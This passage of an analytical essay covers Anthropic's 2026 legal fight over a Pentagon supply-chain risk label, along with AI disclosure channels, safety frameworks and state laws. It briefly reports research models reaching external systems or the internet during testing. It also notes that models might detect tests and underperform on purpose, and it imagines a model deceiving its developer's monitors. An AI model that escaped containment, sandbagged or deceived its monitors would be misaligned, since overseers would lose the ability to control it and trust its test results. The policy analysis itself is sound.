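Section 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and hidden code. The Department's own 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Michael argued that Anthropic's terms gave the company "an operational veto" and so met the definition. Lin held that the law concerns covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

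The Department's account of the danger also kept changing. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of updates. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model. By the summer its lawyers were describing the threat as "model poisoning," meaning hidden changes to a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. That left only the Department's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin found was based on the company's questions and public criticism.

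The Department had also skipped required safeguards. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote this one. The law also requires the Secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. Lin found separately that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no notice and no chance to reply before it acted.

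Lin declined to use the more lenient *Pickering* balancing because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract. The government's lawyer conceded that the balancing covers only decisions about contractual relationships. Lin added that Anthropic would win under it anyway, since a permanent ban at agencies with no security role was disproportionate to a hypothetical risk. She contrasted the case with a 2026 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, refused to find retaliation in an executive order about federal employees' unions. In that case, the hostile remarks appeared only in talking points accompanying the order, which had a legitimate security purpose. Officials who want to exclude a critic in future can learn from this contrast to write neutral orders and gather evidence first.

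Under Lin's order, Anthropic mainly recovered the right to compete for government work and to do business with military contractors. The order did not give Anthropic its contracts back. Lin wrote that the Department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice," and her order allows agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Anthropic also lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against agencies that had taken no action.

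Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government, conceded after the ruling that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review." But he objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses, an argument that persuaded the other court.

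### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Department had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress requires all challenges under that law to be filed in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. On September 25 it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

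The 2018 law defines a supply chain risk more broadly than § 3252. Its definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that a supplier can meet this definition without any bad motive. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a news site that covers AI disputes, quotes the majority's central statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

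According to the majority, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. The opinion says the company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains the model to follow a "constitution," a document whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. Such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic replied that it has no way to switch off a deployed model. The majority answered that the Department will need new versions, that Anthropic shapes each of them through training, and that the military cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber."

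The majority in Washington rejected two procedural arguments that had succeeded in California. It thought Hegseth could reasonably choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every way contractors might use Claude. It also excused the lack of advance notice, because the Department had sent Anthropic its reasons on March 19, received a response and refused in June to reconsider, and the majority therefore saw no sign that an earlier hearing would have helped.

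The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. It found that the Department had acted because of "the company's refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential." Several facts support this conclusion. Anthropic had called for AI regulation for years without losing its clearance, Hegseth's ultimatum concerned only the contract term, and Michael kept negotiating after Amodei's public refusal.

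These facts are good evidence that officials did not exclude Anthropic for its views on regulation. They are weaker evidence that officials did not exclude it for the speech Lin considered, its public criticism of the Department's demand. The majority's conclusion contrasts the refusal with Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology," so it doesn't directly address Michael's complaints about the press. The two courts reached opposite results partly because they considered different speech.

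The majority attributed the security risk to how Anthropic trains Claude, but Anthropic would have trained Claude in much the same way if it had signed the "all lawful uses" clause. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so training can't explain why the Department excluded only Anthropic. The majority could answer that Anthropic's refusal to sign gave the Department reason to expect the company to enforce its limits through training. That position is coherent, but it treats an ordinary feature of AI models as a danger when the supplier is open about its principles.

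### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate," which ends a list in the law that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." Judges often interpret a general word by the words listed with it, and Henderson concluded that "manipulate" here covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She wrote that Congress did not mean the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. On her reading, Anthropic would have won without any ruling on free speech.

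Bot Mutiny reports that she also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat" itself. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but the quoted passages show the opposite, so the summary is probably missing a "not."

The majority had a fair textual point against Lin. Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert" in the older law but "any person" and "manipulate" in the newer one, and judges usually assume that different words have different meanings. The majority could therefore say that it had "no quarrel" with her reading of § 3252. But its own reading of the newer law has few obvious limits. Many office copiers refuse to copy banknotes, and their makers have arguably manipulated the design to deny a function. The Secretary would still have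 to find that excluding such a copier was necessary for national security, so the main safeguard is his judgment.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic, made a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It called the decision troubling and warned that the ruling leaves contractors less certain what might count as a supply chain risk.

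### The two rulings compared

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may "subvert" a national security system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" information technology |
| Measures under review | The president's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 exclusion |
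| Record | Michael's memorandum, the emails, and sworn evidence about Claude that the government did not rebut | Michael's reasons, Anthropic's later objections, and the Department's refusal in June to reconsider |
| Deference to officials | Considerable on security, but not when their own conduct contradicts the fear they describe | Very strong, because officials must weigh the risks |
| Restrictions on Claude | The usage policy is a contractual promise, and the Department tests each model before using it | Anthropic trains restrictions into each version, and they have blocked government work |
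| Main cause of the punishment | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

The majority wrote that it is "the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin accepted that judges owe officials deference on security, but thought that officials had forfeited much of it by threatening to conscript Anthropic as essential to national defense and by telling the company after the designation that a deal was close.

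The two accounts of Claude conflict less than they seem to, because Lin was mostly describing the version the Department already had, which Anthropic could not alter, while the majority was mostly describing the next version, which Anthropic would train. They also drew opposite conclusions, probably from some of the same events. Lin read the definition in § 3252 as including malice, and Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not trouble her because nothing in the record suggested that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously. The majority read § 4713 as not requiring malice, so under its reading a well-meant refusal counts as evidence of risk.

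### Speaking, refusing, and doing both

A developer that only speaks has the best protection. It might publish an error rate or criticize the policy on autonomous weapons while accepting the government's terms, or while having no government contract. Both courts regard such speech as protected, and officials may not designate the company a security risk because of it. An agency that ended a contract over such speech would have to justify the decision under the *Pickering* balancing test. The developer would still need to prove motive. Anthropic had unusually good proof because the president and the Secretary announced their reasons on social media, but few officials will be so open after Lin's order.

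Protected speech can also become evidence. The D.C. Circuit's majority quoted Anthropic executives on how training gives Claude its values, and used their descriptions to show that the company controls what Claude will do. The First Amendment generally allows this, because using a statement to establish a fact does not punish the speaker for making it. An agency may later cite a developer's public description of its training in the same way.

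A developer that quietly refuses a term has much less protection. Both courts agree that the Department may buy from someone else. Since September, the Department can also exclude the company under § 4713, even as a subcontractor, on the ground that its restrictions are a security risk. Any agency head can use the same law. Lin's narrower reading of § 3252 gives limited practical help because the Department can use the broader § 4713 next time. Neither law allows the Secretary to forbid contractors from doing any business with a supplier, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's attempt to do so.

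When a developer refuses and says so in public, the government can answer a retaliation claim by pointing to the refusal. Speaking out doesn't shield the company from any consequence that a silent refusal would have brought, but the company doesn't forfeit anything by doing so. A judge can still strike down punishment that goes beyond those consequences, as Lin did with Hegseth's ban.

Under either ruling, a developer that has already decided to refuse gains little legal safety from staying quiet. If the majority was right about the cause, Anthropic would have been excluded even if Amodei had published nothing, and if Lin was right, the government broke the law by punishing him for publishing.

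The practical case for silence is stronger, because courts work slowly. Lin suspended the California measures after 27 days and gave her final ruling after six months. The § 4713 exclusion stayed in force throughout. In early March the Department had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. That deadline passed in early September, about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled, so even a victory there would have come too late to keep Claude in place. A smaller company might have run out of money while waiting for a ruling in its favor.

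The D.C. Circuit's ruling protects developers less than Lin's does, and it also has wider reach. Its reading of § 4713 applies across the country because only that court and the Supreme Court can review an exclusion under that law. Lin is a trial judge, so other judges do not have to follow her reasoning.

A developer can still improve its position before any dispute. Lin relied heavily on Anthropic's record of old restrictions, respectful emails and written offers of help. Publishing restrictions before signing a contract can therefore give a court evidence that officials once accepted them, and it also helps in negotiations. If the developer later refuses a new term, giving its reasons in the same measured words in public and in private makes it harder for officials to present the refusal as an attack.

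### The appeals still pending

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before either the same three judges or all the court's active judges (en banc). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, that he skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American businesses now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

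The court had not acted on the petition by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few such requests. But this request is stronger than most because the panel was divided, the dissent concerned the meaning of the statute, and only this court can interpret the law. If the judges agree to rehear the case, they will normally set aside the panel's judgment in the meantime, but the exclusion will stay in force unless they also suspend it.

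The government appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was still on hold as of Lin's August order. Because the appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction, the government would also have to appeal the final judgment to overturn her findings on retaliation. The Ninth Circuit could then agree with her about § 3252 without contradicting the D.C. Circuit, because the two courts would be interpreting differently worded laws. Agreeing with her about motive would be harder, because the two courts would then have given different explanations of why the same officials punished the same company. That conflict would give the Supreme Court more reason to take the case.

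## Choosing where to publish a limit

A developer that decides to state a limit publicly also has to choose where to publish it. Anthropic could put the same sentence about autonomous weapons in its usage policy, a system card, a post by its chief executive or a prospectus for investors, and the legal effect would differ each time. A chief executive can usually contradict an earlier post without breaking the law, but a company may owe investors billions of dollars for a false statement in its prospectus.

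### Eight channels compared

A behavior specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, is a developer's published account of how it wants its models to act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices deceptive business claims.

| Channel | Limit it suits | Who can enforce it | What a false statement costs | How easily it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
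| Usage policy | Use restrictions | The developer, against its customers | FTC action if the developer claims to enforce rules it ignores | At will, but a negotiated version needs the customer's consent |
| System card | Technical limits | Nobody directly | FTC action, and damaging evidence in lawsuits | With each new model |
| Safety framework | Capability thresholds | State attorneys general and the EU's AI Office, where the law requires the framework | Fines | At will, though California requires published reasons |
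| Behavior specification | Trained refusals | Nobody directly | FTC action, in principle | At will |
| Executive statement | Red lines | Nobody directly | Mostly lost trust | Within hours, but people notice |
| Sworn court declaration | Technical facts in dispute | The judge and the opposing party | Court sanctions, or prison for perjury | The witness can correct it, but not quietly |
| Securities filing | What a limit may cost the business | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Damages, possibly in the billions | By public amendment |
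| Other filing required by law | Test summaries and safety incidents | The regulator that receives it | Fines | On a schedule set by law |

System cards look weak in this table because no official is responsible for enforcing them, but lawyers have cited them in litigation. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide are suing over his extensive use of ChatGPT. Business Law Today explains that the parents cite OpenAI's own documentation to show that the company knew of the risk, while OpenAI cites the same documentation to show that it tested the system and built safeguards. An amended complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed a "suicide guardrail." The case is a warning against publishing a weakness and then doing nothing about it, or leaving an old card online after removing a safeguard it describes.

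A behavior specification is a poor place to publish a limit on military use. Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, covers only its mainline, general-access models, so readers cannot learn from it how Claude Gov behaves. A court can still use the document against Anthropic, as the D.C. Circuit did.

An executive statement is the fastest channel and the easiest to make unconditional. On the day Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It also told customers that a designation could legally cover only their use of Claude on the Department's contracts. Anthropic could not have waited for the next system card to publish either message. But no outsider can enforce the promise, and a later chief executive could drop it.

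A witness who lies in a sworn declaration risks up to five years in prison for perjury, and the other side can question the witness and bring its own evidence. Anthropic's sworn evidence that it cannot alter a deployed model was persuasive in California partly because the government had the chance to rebut it and did not. A developer can't plan on using declarations, though, because they require a lawsuit and address only the issues in that case.

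Anthropic could have made its position on autonomous weapons clearer by dividing it between documents. The measured error rate belongs in a system card, the rule for customers belongs in the usage policy, and an executive statement can refer readers to both. If test results improved, Anthropic would update the card, but the rule would stay in force until the company chose to change it. Readers would then know which part of the position was out of date.

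### How developers report on a capability threshold

A developer needs two documents to report on a capability threshold. It defines the threshold in its safety framework, then reports in each new model's system card whether that model has reached it. A developer that publishes the definition first can't easily change it to fit the results.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

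His doubt is reasonable, because a negative finding is harder to prove than a positive one. One successful demonstration shows that a model can do something, but a failed attempt may mean only that the testers wrote poor prompts, gave the model too few tools or stopped too early, or that the model detected the test and underperformed. Testers also can't complete an experiment involving a new pathogen, so they have to rely on partial tasks and expert opinion. Developers also have a commercial reason to find that their models are below a threshold, since crossing one brings extra work and delay. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold, or may have, therefore deserves more weight than a finding that it has not.

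In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It also tightened the network access and permissions of its research systems, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing.

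In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Pausing one training run is less than that. But OpenAI had found only that Astra "may" meet the threshold, so the rule arguably did not apply yet. If a developer specifies its response only for definite findings, it can improvise when a finding is probable, as most early findings will be. A better threshold would include a second rule for probable findings, such as a pause of fixed length while testing continues.

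OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documents. Ideally these would be safety cases, meaning full arguments about risk supported by evidence, as in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI called that standard "an aspirational north star." *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, described how the company controls its models during research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. It also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and a model needs a review before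 it moves to the next stage.

Anthropic reported a result measured against a threshold, while most of what OpenAI published in November describes safeguards. The figure of 35 seconds is useful because an auditor with access could test it by issuing a halt order and timing the response. A promise to monitor models closely is hard to test because almost any event would be consistent with it.

OpenAI keeps two safety frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices match California's law and the EU's code of practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power, and covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic similarly published a compliance framework for California in December 2025,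 separate from its voluntary policy.

The split is sensible because a company that could be fined for missing any ambitious promise would make fewer of them. But a company's strictest commitments may then be the ones that no attorney general can enforce. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk partly addresses this, because it applies wherever a developer makes the statement. A company would violate the ban by falsely claiming to follow its voluntary framework, but not by openly abandoning that framework.

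### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and that act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act reaches further. Most large developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU Act's rules on the most capable models.

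| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations | Much the same developers | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, whatever their revenue |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | A safety framework and similar reports | Summaries of the framework and of reports on each model, where the public needs them to assess or reduce risk |
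| What goes to officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | A registration and ownership details | The full framework, and a full report on each model by the time it goes on sale |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
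| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for safety staff | General state employment law | The EU's whistleblower directive |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or another law | Similar | Safeguards and commercial secrets in the public version, and national security law in the official one |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

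In California, the safety framework must explain how the developer defines its capability thresholds, how it tests for them and what it does when a model reaches one. The developer chooses the thresholds. The state can punish a developer for ignoring its own framework, but has no power under this law to reject a threshold as too high. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Transparency reports must list a model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on its use, which includes the public ban on weapons work in Anthropic's usage policy but almost certainly not terms the company negotiated with one customer.

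The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A year of revenue at that rate would put the company's maximum fine in the EU at about $2 billion. The American laws matter more for the written record they create than for their fines. Once a developer has told the state in writing how it tests for biological risk, plaintiffs, journalists and its own staff can compare its conduct with what it wrote.

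In practice, New York's 72-hour deadline will determine how quickly developers must report incidents that both states cover. A developer that discovers on a Monday that its model has deceived the company's monitors, in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, would have to report it to New York by Thursday and to California by the Tuesday two weeks later. Neither report is released directly to the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and instead publishes an anonymized summary once a year.

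Under the EU's code, developers give the AI Office their full reasoning, including the level of risk they consider acceptable, while the public may get only a summary. An official who knows the subject can ask better questions than most readers of a website. But a government that wants a limit removed has fewer people to persuade if only one office has read it.

**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. They must reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. The act doesn't protect leaks to newspapers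 or cover most engineers and salespeople. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law, which protects reports of illegal or dangerous practices. Illinois also has a general whistleblower statute.

SB 53 does little to help an employee who learns that a military customer is ignoring a use restriction, because a federal agency's breach of contract doesn't violate the act and usually isn't a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. Federal law does protect employees of defense contractors who tell Congress or an inspector general about gross mismanagement of a contract or a substantial danger to public safety. It doesn't protect employees who give classified information to people not authorized to receive it.

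**Redaction.** California lets a developer remove what it must in order to protect national security, but the developer has to describe what it removed and why, as far as the secret allows, and keep the full text for five years. A published report might therefore contain a note like this invented one:

> We removed two paragraphs of test prompts to protect public safety, and one table of results to protect national security.

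This rule is better than it looks because the note tells readers that test results exist, that someone considers them sensitive, and what reason the company gave. The attorney general can also demand the table later. The rule's weakness is that the developer decides first whether to redact, and it may be negotiating with an agency that would prefer to keep the table hidden. The statute allows redaction only where it is "necessary," but nobody has to approve the developer's judgment in advance.

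### Whether these laws reach military models

None of the state laws exempts a model simply because the military is the customer. In California, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, and a federal agency is a third party. A government version that counts as a new or substantially modified frontier model would therefore need its own transparency report.

Other parts of SB 53 undo most of this. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so an agency could probably prevent a report on a model built for it by requiring secrecy in the contract. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government." Autonomous weapons would otherwise fit the definition quite well, since it covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion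 in damage, when a model acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder if a person did it. A weapon that killed 60 bystanders by mistake could meet all of these conditions, but a developer assessing risks in advance may leave this one out if it assumes the government will act lawfully. Mass surveillance is not covered even without the exclusion, because it doesn't kill anyone.

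New York copied much of California's text, so the result there is probably the same, and Illinois's law is similar. The EU's AI Act has a clearer boundary. It doesn't apply to systems that a public or private supplier provides exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, but it still covers a general-purpose model that a company also sells to European businesses. Claude Gov runs on classified American networks and is not on the European market.

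So none of these laws would have required Anthropic to publish the two restrictions that caused its dispute with the Department, in the form that bound the Department. Legislators wrote them to make capability thresholds public, mainly for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The public learned what Anthropic's military contracts excluded because the company chose to reveal it and a court later published the record.

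### What federal buyers ask for, and what they want removed

The US government also gets information about limits as a customer. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It carries out an order by President Trump against what he calls "woke AI" and requires agencies that buy large language models to collect at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, and guidance for users. The vendor must also give users a way to report outputs that break the order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In some cases agencies may ask for more, including how the company trained the model, what hidden instructions it receives and how it scored on tests of bias.

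The memorandum's purpose is to find political bias, but an agency that reads the system card before buying will also learn about technical limits. The vendor gives the system card and other documents to the agency and has no duty to publish them, although large developers mostly do so already. The president's order also allows exceptions for national security systems, where an undisclosed limit could do the most damage.

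Twelve weeks later, another agency took nearly the opposite approach. In March 2026, a week after the president told agencies to stop using Claude, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a standard AI clause for the contracts through which much of the civilian government buys. The clause would require vendors to license their systems for any lawful government purpose, and the systems could not refuse to answer because of a vendor's discretionary policies. Vendors would also have to disclose whether they had modified their systems to comply with any regulatory framework other than the federal government's.

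The two documents together would require a vendor to give the agency its acceptable use policy and agree not to apply much of it. These demands are consistent if the agency wants the policy only as information about how the commercial product behaves. But vendors will have less reason to write detailed restrictions if a large customer treats each one as a defect to remove.

| Official demand | Technical limits | Use restrictions | Capability thresholds |
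|---|---|---|---|
| State safety laws | Publish summaries of tests for catastrophic risk | Publish those that apply generally | Publish |
| OMB memorandum | Give the agency the card | Give the agency the policy | No separate demand |
| GSA's proposed clause | No demand for removal | Remove, for lawful government use | Could override refusals that serve as safeguards |
| Hegseth's AI strategy | No demand for removal | Remove, for lawful military use | No direct demand |
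| Securities law | Disclose if important to investors | Disclose if important to investors | Disclose if important to investors |

Officials who object to limits thus object mainly to use restrictions. No federal buyer has asked vendors to hide error rates, and a developer under pressure can keep publishing technical limits even after it gives up its restrictions. The difficult cases are safeguards that work by having the model refuse requests. For example, a developer may train its model to refuse detailed questions about dangerous viruses because the model has reached a biological threshold. An official at a public health agency could call that a discretionary policy and demand its removal under GSA's wording, even though the developer had promised California to keep such a safeguard. GSA could solve this by exempting safeguards that a published safety framework requires.

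The federal government is also trying to remove some of the laws that compel disclosure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force succeeded against SB 53 and similar state laws, American developers would still have to give documents to federal buyers and investors, but they would have to disclose much less to the public.

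### What Anthropic had to tell its investors

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose the facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, including its legal disputes and main risks. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, Form S-1, on June 1 and made it public on October 26. By mid-November, the company had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

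Lawyers take this channel seriously because the potential damages are large. Under the Securities Act of 1933, once the registration takes effect, buyers can recover losses caused by a false or misleading statement of an important fact without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The law caps total damages at the offering price, which would be about $58 billion to $64 billion for this sale. Real damages would be far lower, since they depend on how far the falsehood made the shares fall, but even one percent of the cap is several hundred times California's maximum fine. Congress also excluded forecasts made in initial public offerings from the protection it gives other company forecasts.

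In the prospectus, Anthropic described the dispute as a danger to its business. After recounting the president's order and the designation, it warned investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions," according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In the risk section, which takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, Anthropic also warned that customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra contract protections, and that its reputation might suffer however the lawsuits end, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

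The filing also showed how much further the government's power over the company extends. In June the Department of Commerce restricted exports of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer to make sure it complied. Commerce later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic warned that similar measures could return. Losing two leading models for any length of time could easily hurt a company more than losing the Department's $200 million agreement.

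Anthropic disclosed the risks of speaking out in its IPO filing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes its warning that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures." Anthropic listed possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. It did not name the president or promise to be quieter, and said it expected to keep taking public positions on AI policy. Because Anthropic was asking investors for about $60 billion, saying this in the filing is better evidence of resolve than saying it in a blog post.

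In March Anthropic gave a judge a forecast of losses in the billions, but in its October warning about revenue it told investors only that material losses "may" occur. Both statements can be honest, because the court suspended the harshest measures in between. The word "may" also matters legally, because in a 2023 case against Facebook the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over a warning that described a misuse of data as hypothetical when it had already happened. A careful lawyer would therefore avoid "may" if large losses had already occurred. The wording suggests, though it doesn't prove, that by October the dispute had cost Anthropic much less than it had feared.

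Investor protection law has a narrow purpose, so it produces narrow disclosures. Investors need to know what the two restrictions might cost. They have little need for Claude's error rate in choosing targets, and a company can satisfy them without giving one. The company is also promoting its shares while it warns about them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company by playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. Nolan, by contrast, found the warnings unusually stark, since few companies tell investors that their product could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Both readings are fair, because the warning is extraordinary for a prospectus but milder than Amodei's public estimate, which Nolan reports, of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

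Anthropic can change the filing. In early November it added its third-quarter results and, according to Rijo, new text on AI safety. The SEC keeps every public version online, so anyone can compare them. Most developers don't offer this for their usage policies.

The prospectus also shows who could drop a red line after the sale. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That gives them a legal defense if they turn down a lucrative contract. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, and a special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Outside shareholders would therefore have little power to make Anthropic accept an "all lawful uses" clause, though the founders and the board could still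 choose to accept one.

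## Wording a red line so that outsiders can test it

Outsiders can hold a developer to a red line only if two of them, given the same facts, would agree on whether it forbids a particular use. Nobody has defined "mass" in Anthropic's red line against mass surveillance, so the company's directors could sign a contract that allows the Department of War to profile 50,000 Americans and still tell the public that Claude does no "mass" surveillance.

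### Six questions

The same six questions help in reading a red line and in drafting one. The sample answers are invented.

| Question | An answer that leaves the line loose | An answer that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| What act does the line forbid? | "Abusive surveillance" | Building profiles of people in the United States from location records |
| Whom does it bind? | "Our technology will not be used" | The agency, its contractors and anyone who receives the model's output from them |
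| What exceptions does it allow? | "Where appropriate" | People named in a court order |
| Which law does it refer to, and as of what date? | "Applicable law" | None, or a named statute as it stood on the day of signing |
| Who decides a disputed case? | No answer | A named arbitrator with a security clearance |
| What follows a breach? | "We take violations seriously" | The developer may end the contract and say publicly that it has |

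A promise to obey "applicable law" normally refers to whatever law applies on the day of the use, so the promise changes whenever the law does. This is easy to overlook because the phrase sounds firm. The standard stays the same if the promise specifies the law as of a particular date.

### Anthropic's two prohibitions

In his statement of February 26, 2026, Amodei named two uses and wrote that Anthropic's contracts with the Department had never included them. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop "entirely," so the prohibition does not cover partially autonomous weapons.

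Amodei gave an example of mass domestic surveillance, the profiling of Americans from purchased records, but did not define it. The example shows that the prohibition covers some surveillance that is legal today. But he also supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions," and counterintelligence officers often investigate people inside the United States. Readers can't tell how many people those officers could profile before Anthropic would call it mass surveillance.

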